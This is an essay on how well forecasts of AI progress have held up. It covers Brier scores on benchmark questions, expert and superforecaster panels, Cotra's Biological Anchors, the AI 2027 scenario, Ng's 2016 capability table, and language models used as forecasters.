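The same people gave a 60% probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although two of the three forecasts were above 50%. Three related questions about one company's ratings can't show much about anyone's skill.

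Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks. A forecaster's accuracy in predicting benchmark results a year ahead is therefore little help in deciding whose date for human-level AI to believe.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

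The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score an AI system would get on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

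The apparent jump of five years' predicted progress in a few weeks rests on only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post pointed out. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With so few problems, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points. The experts were too pessimistic, but this test alone can't show by how much.

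In April and May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes.

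Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate from 2025. A four-month doubling time, closer to more recent estimates, would have given about 6.4 hours. The experts' median matches an extension of the older, slower trend, whether or not they reasoned that way.

Even very good forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. She made new predictions in mid-January 2026, but she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March her forecast for METR's 50% horizon already looked clearly too low.

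### Promised systems that did not arrive

Forecasts have also overestimated progress. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have average human intelligence and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Carlini (2025) cites this prediction in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* and says he made the opposite mistake, treating language models as toys until well after GPT-3.

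More recent examples come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions. The only success was the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

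The site chooses the loudest predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of any forecaster's success rate. But the one successful prediction was about an exam, and three of the four failures were about paid work. That fits the evidence that AI systems do better on benchmarks than in jobs. The forecasters' incentives also differed, since three of the four failed predictions came from heads of AI companies, who gain from high expectations.

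Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little. He suggests that when a leader promised something within six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. That rule would have helped with near-term claims, but Hinton's and Minsky's forecasts would still have been wrong.

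Scores for dated forecasts depend on who grades them. Fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86% for one set of his predictions, but *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* puts it at 7% for the same set. The annual State of AI Report ends with about ten predictions, which its own team grades the next year. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Neither percentage is very informative without an estimate of how likely each event seemed at the time, because anyone can score 90% by predicting nearly certain events.

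### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* used an explicit model to predict a date for human-level AI. She used several comparisons with biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain, to estimate how much training compute it might need. She then estimated how fast available compute would grow and calculated when it would reach that amount. Her median forecast was the early 2050s.

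Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast used effective compute, the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use them. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her inputs with later data from Epoch AI. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she left out the trend towards longer training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year and Epoch put at 200%.

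To see how much this number matters, suppose human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of some starting model, and the actual number of operations grows 3.6-fold a year in both cases.

| | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in operations | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3 times |
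| Yearly growth in effective compute | 4.7 times | 10.8 times |
| Time to grow a trillionfold | 18 years | 12 years |

A forecaster could predict the data-centre boom perfectly and still get the date wrong by six years. If the true requirement were a thousand times higher than assumed, the date would be another four and a half years later at the slower rate.

Cotra based her 30% estimate mainly on a study of image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had halved about every 16 months over seven years, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered this figure because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but could not yet do so for human-level AI. The adjustment went the wrong way, although her reason was sensible. Later research found that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the obvious gains,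 than on hard ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

Astral Codex Ten says a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and is about twenty years too late. This judgment compares the date with other forecasts, because human-level AI has not arrived under any widely accepted definition. So far, only the inputs to Cotra's forecast can be scored. She moved her date to 2040 in 2022. The institute's expert panel still gave a median of 2050 in spring 2026, using a demanding definition and assuming human-level AI arrives this century.

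### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding at the start of 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario contained many numbers that people could check, though it was not every author's central forecast. Lifland's median for human-level AI was around 2031 at one point in 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*) estimated in February 2026 that progress on the scenario's numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of real time covers about eight months of the scenario. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives a range of 70% to 90%.

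If progress stayed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 90%, counting from the scenario's publication, they would run from about March 2027 to late April 2028. The authors don't treat this as a forecast because, before allowing for any speed-up from AI research assistants, they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The pace also depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58% to 66% in February, but the median of the individual predictions was 84%. They explain why they prefer the lower figures, and few forecasters check themselves this openly. But they are grading their own work, and so far they have graded only the part of the scenario before AI takes over coding. Data from 2025 can't test the prediction that made the scenario famous, which is that progress accelerates rapidly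 after that point.

### Abilities nobody listed

In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could do. He also offered a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. The rule was a reasonable description of systems that labelled images and transcribed speech.

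Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that Ng's table omitted question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities that seemed most important by 2025. A forecaster who perfectly predicted progress on every item in the table would have missed most of what happened. Ng's rule did not imply that longer tasks were out of reach, so it was more incomplete than false.

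Erdil finds the same mistake in economics, where some researchers expected future AI to be a better version of what they could already see. In an influential 2013 paper, Frey and Osborne assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. After 2012, when the best systems were good at classifying things, some economists began to describe AI as cheap prediction.

He recommends trend extrapolation for tasks AI can already do a little. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from the resources the human brain needs. He estimates that 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system as capable as a person, given algorithms as good as the brain's. Nobody knows how long it will take to find those algorithms, so his estimate of at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 depends on a guess about this. *Biological Anchors* used similar reasoning, and its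 record so far is mixed.

A scoring rule can't measure an omission like Ng's, because nobody gave a probability to abilities that weren't on the list. Benchmark forecasts have the same weakness, since Steinhardt's forecasters could be scored on MATH but not on an ability that had no benchmark in 2021.

### Language models as forecasters

A language model that forecasts AI progress combines both kinds of pattern-matching, since it learned from past text and predicts what similar systems will do. Its forecasts are hard to test on past events because its training data may include the outcomes.

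Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tried to prevent this. They collected 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI, and dated each by the earliest version they could find. They removed the names of new methods from the questions. Their main results cover only advances that appeared after a model's training data ended.

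Models were good at recognising how an advance would come about. Given four possible approaches, GPT-5.4 chose the right one 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date, it was right 49% of the time, and all six models scored between 45% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. They also predicted dates that were too late, by a median of 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for the older GPT-4o.

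The yes-or-no result may reflect more than poor forecasting. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on advances from before its cutoff, even though it could have read about them. Many of these questions contain a slightly altered version of a real finding, so they also test whether a model can tell two very specific claims apart.

The late dates also partly reflect the choice of questions, because Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had already happened. Suppose a model gives each of 100 possible advances a 10% chance of appearing within a year, and ten appear. The model is perfectly calibrated, but a test that includes only those ten will make its forecasts look too late. Wu and colleagues also report that always answering with the average date beats every model, but no forecaster could have known that average in advance.

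One question avoids this problem because the researchers wrote it before the outcome. In April 2026 the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, was 79.6%, and they asked the models when it would reach 83%. It did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

The researchers also gave people and GPT-4o the same background material on 100 advances in AI. People got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. However, the people answered after the events. They were told to skip anything they recognised, but they may still have known how the field had developed. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the result doesn't show that people outperform current systems.

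Language models have quickly become better at forecasting general events, such as elections and economic data. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that the best models still trailed superforecasters. A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. In September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus tournament for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

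Part of this success may come from prediction markets, because some ForecastBench questions include the current market price, which already combines many people's judgments. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculates that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including the superforecasters' median, clearly beat that price. Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress more than most, so matching them is weak evidence that a system can forecast AI well. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says researchers still need to learn how far these systems' skill carries over to other kinds of question.

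### Many forecasts, one period of growth

| Forecaster and method | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind forecasters, judgement (2021) | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too low |
| Steinhardt, judgement with a list of causes (2022) | MATH in June 2023 | 69.6%, his 41st percentile | Slightly high |
| Superforecasters, judgement (2022) | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Happened | Too low |
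| Survey of 421 people, judgement and trends | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | 40.7% | Very small |
| Same survey | $16 billion in revenue | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Expert panel, judgement (2025) | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | At least 33% | Too low |
| Musk, public prediction | AI smarter than any human by end of 2025 | Did not happen | Too early |
| Cotra, explicit model (2020) | Algorithms improve about 30% a year | About 200% a year | Too low |
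| Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, scenario (2025) | Progress at the scenario's pace | 70–90% of it by August 2026 | Too fast |
| GPT-5.4, language model | Dates of scientific advances | Median error of 6.5 months | Too late |

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low, while promises about finished products have mostly been too early. But these outcomes are far from independent. The forecasts for MATH and the Olympiad missed largely because language models learned mathematics faster than people expected. An optimist has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten unrelated questions right if each has even odds, but the chance is closer to 1 in 2 if all ten depend on whether AI keeps improving quickly.

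Experts beat superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, but it is hard to tell whether this was because they understood AI better or because they were more optimistic. Experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where it made their forecasts less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters might have been more accurate on AI too.

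Almost every outcome so far comes from a few years in which spending and capability both grew fast. Forecasters who predicted a slowdown have done badly, including those who fitted an S-curve that bent in June 2025, but no method has yet been tested during a real slowdown. Carlini uses the space program to show how a track record from a period of fast growth can mislead. NASA's share of the American federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and fourfold in the next four, and astronauts reached the moon in 1969. Anyone who chose a space forecaster that year by past accuracy would probably have picked someone who expected a moon base soon, even though NASA's share of the budget was already falling.
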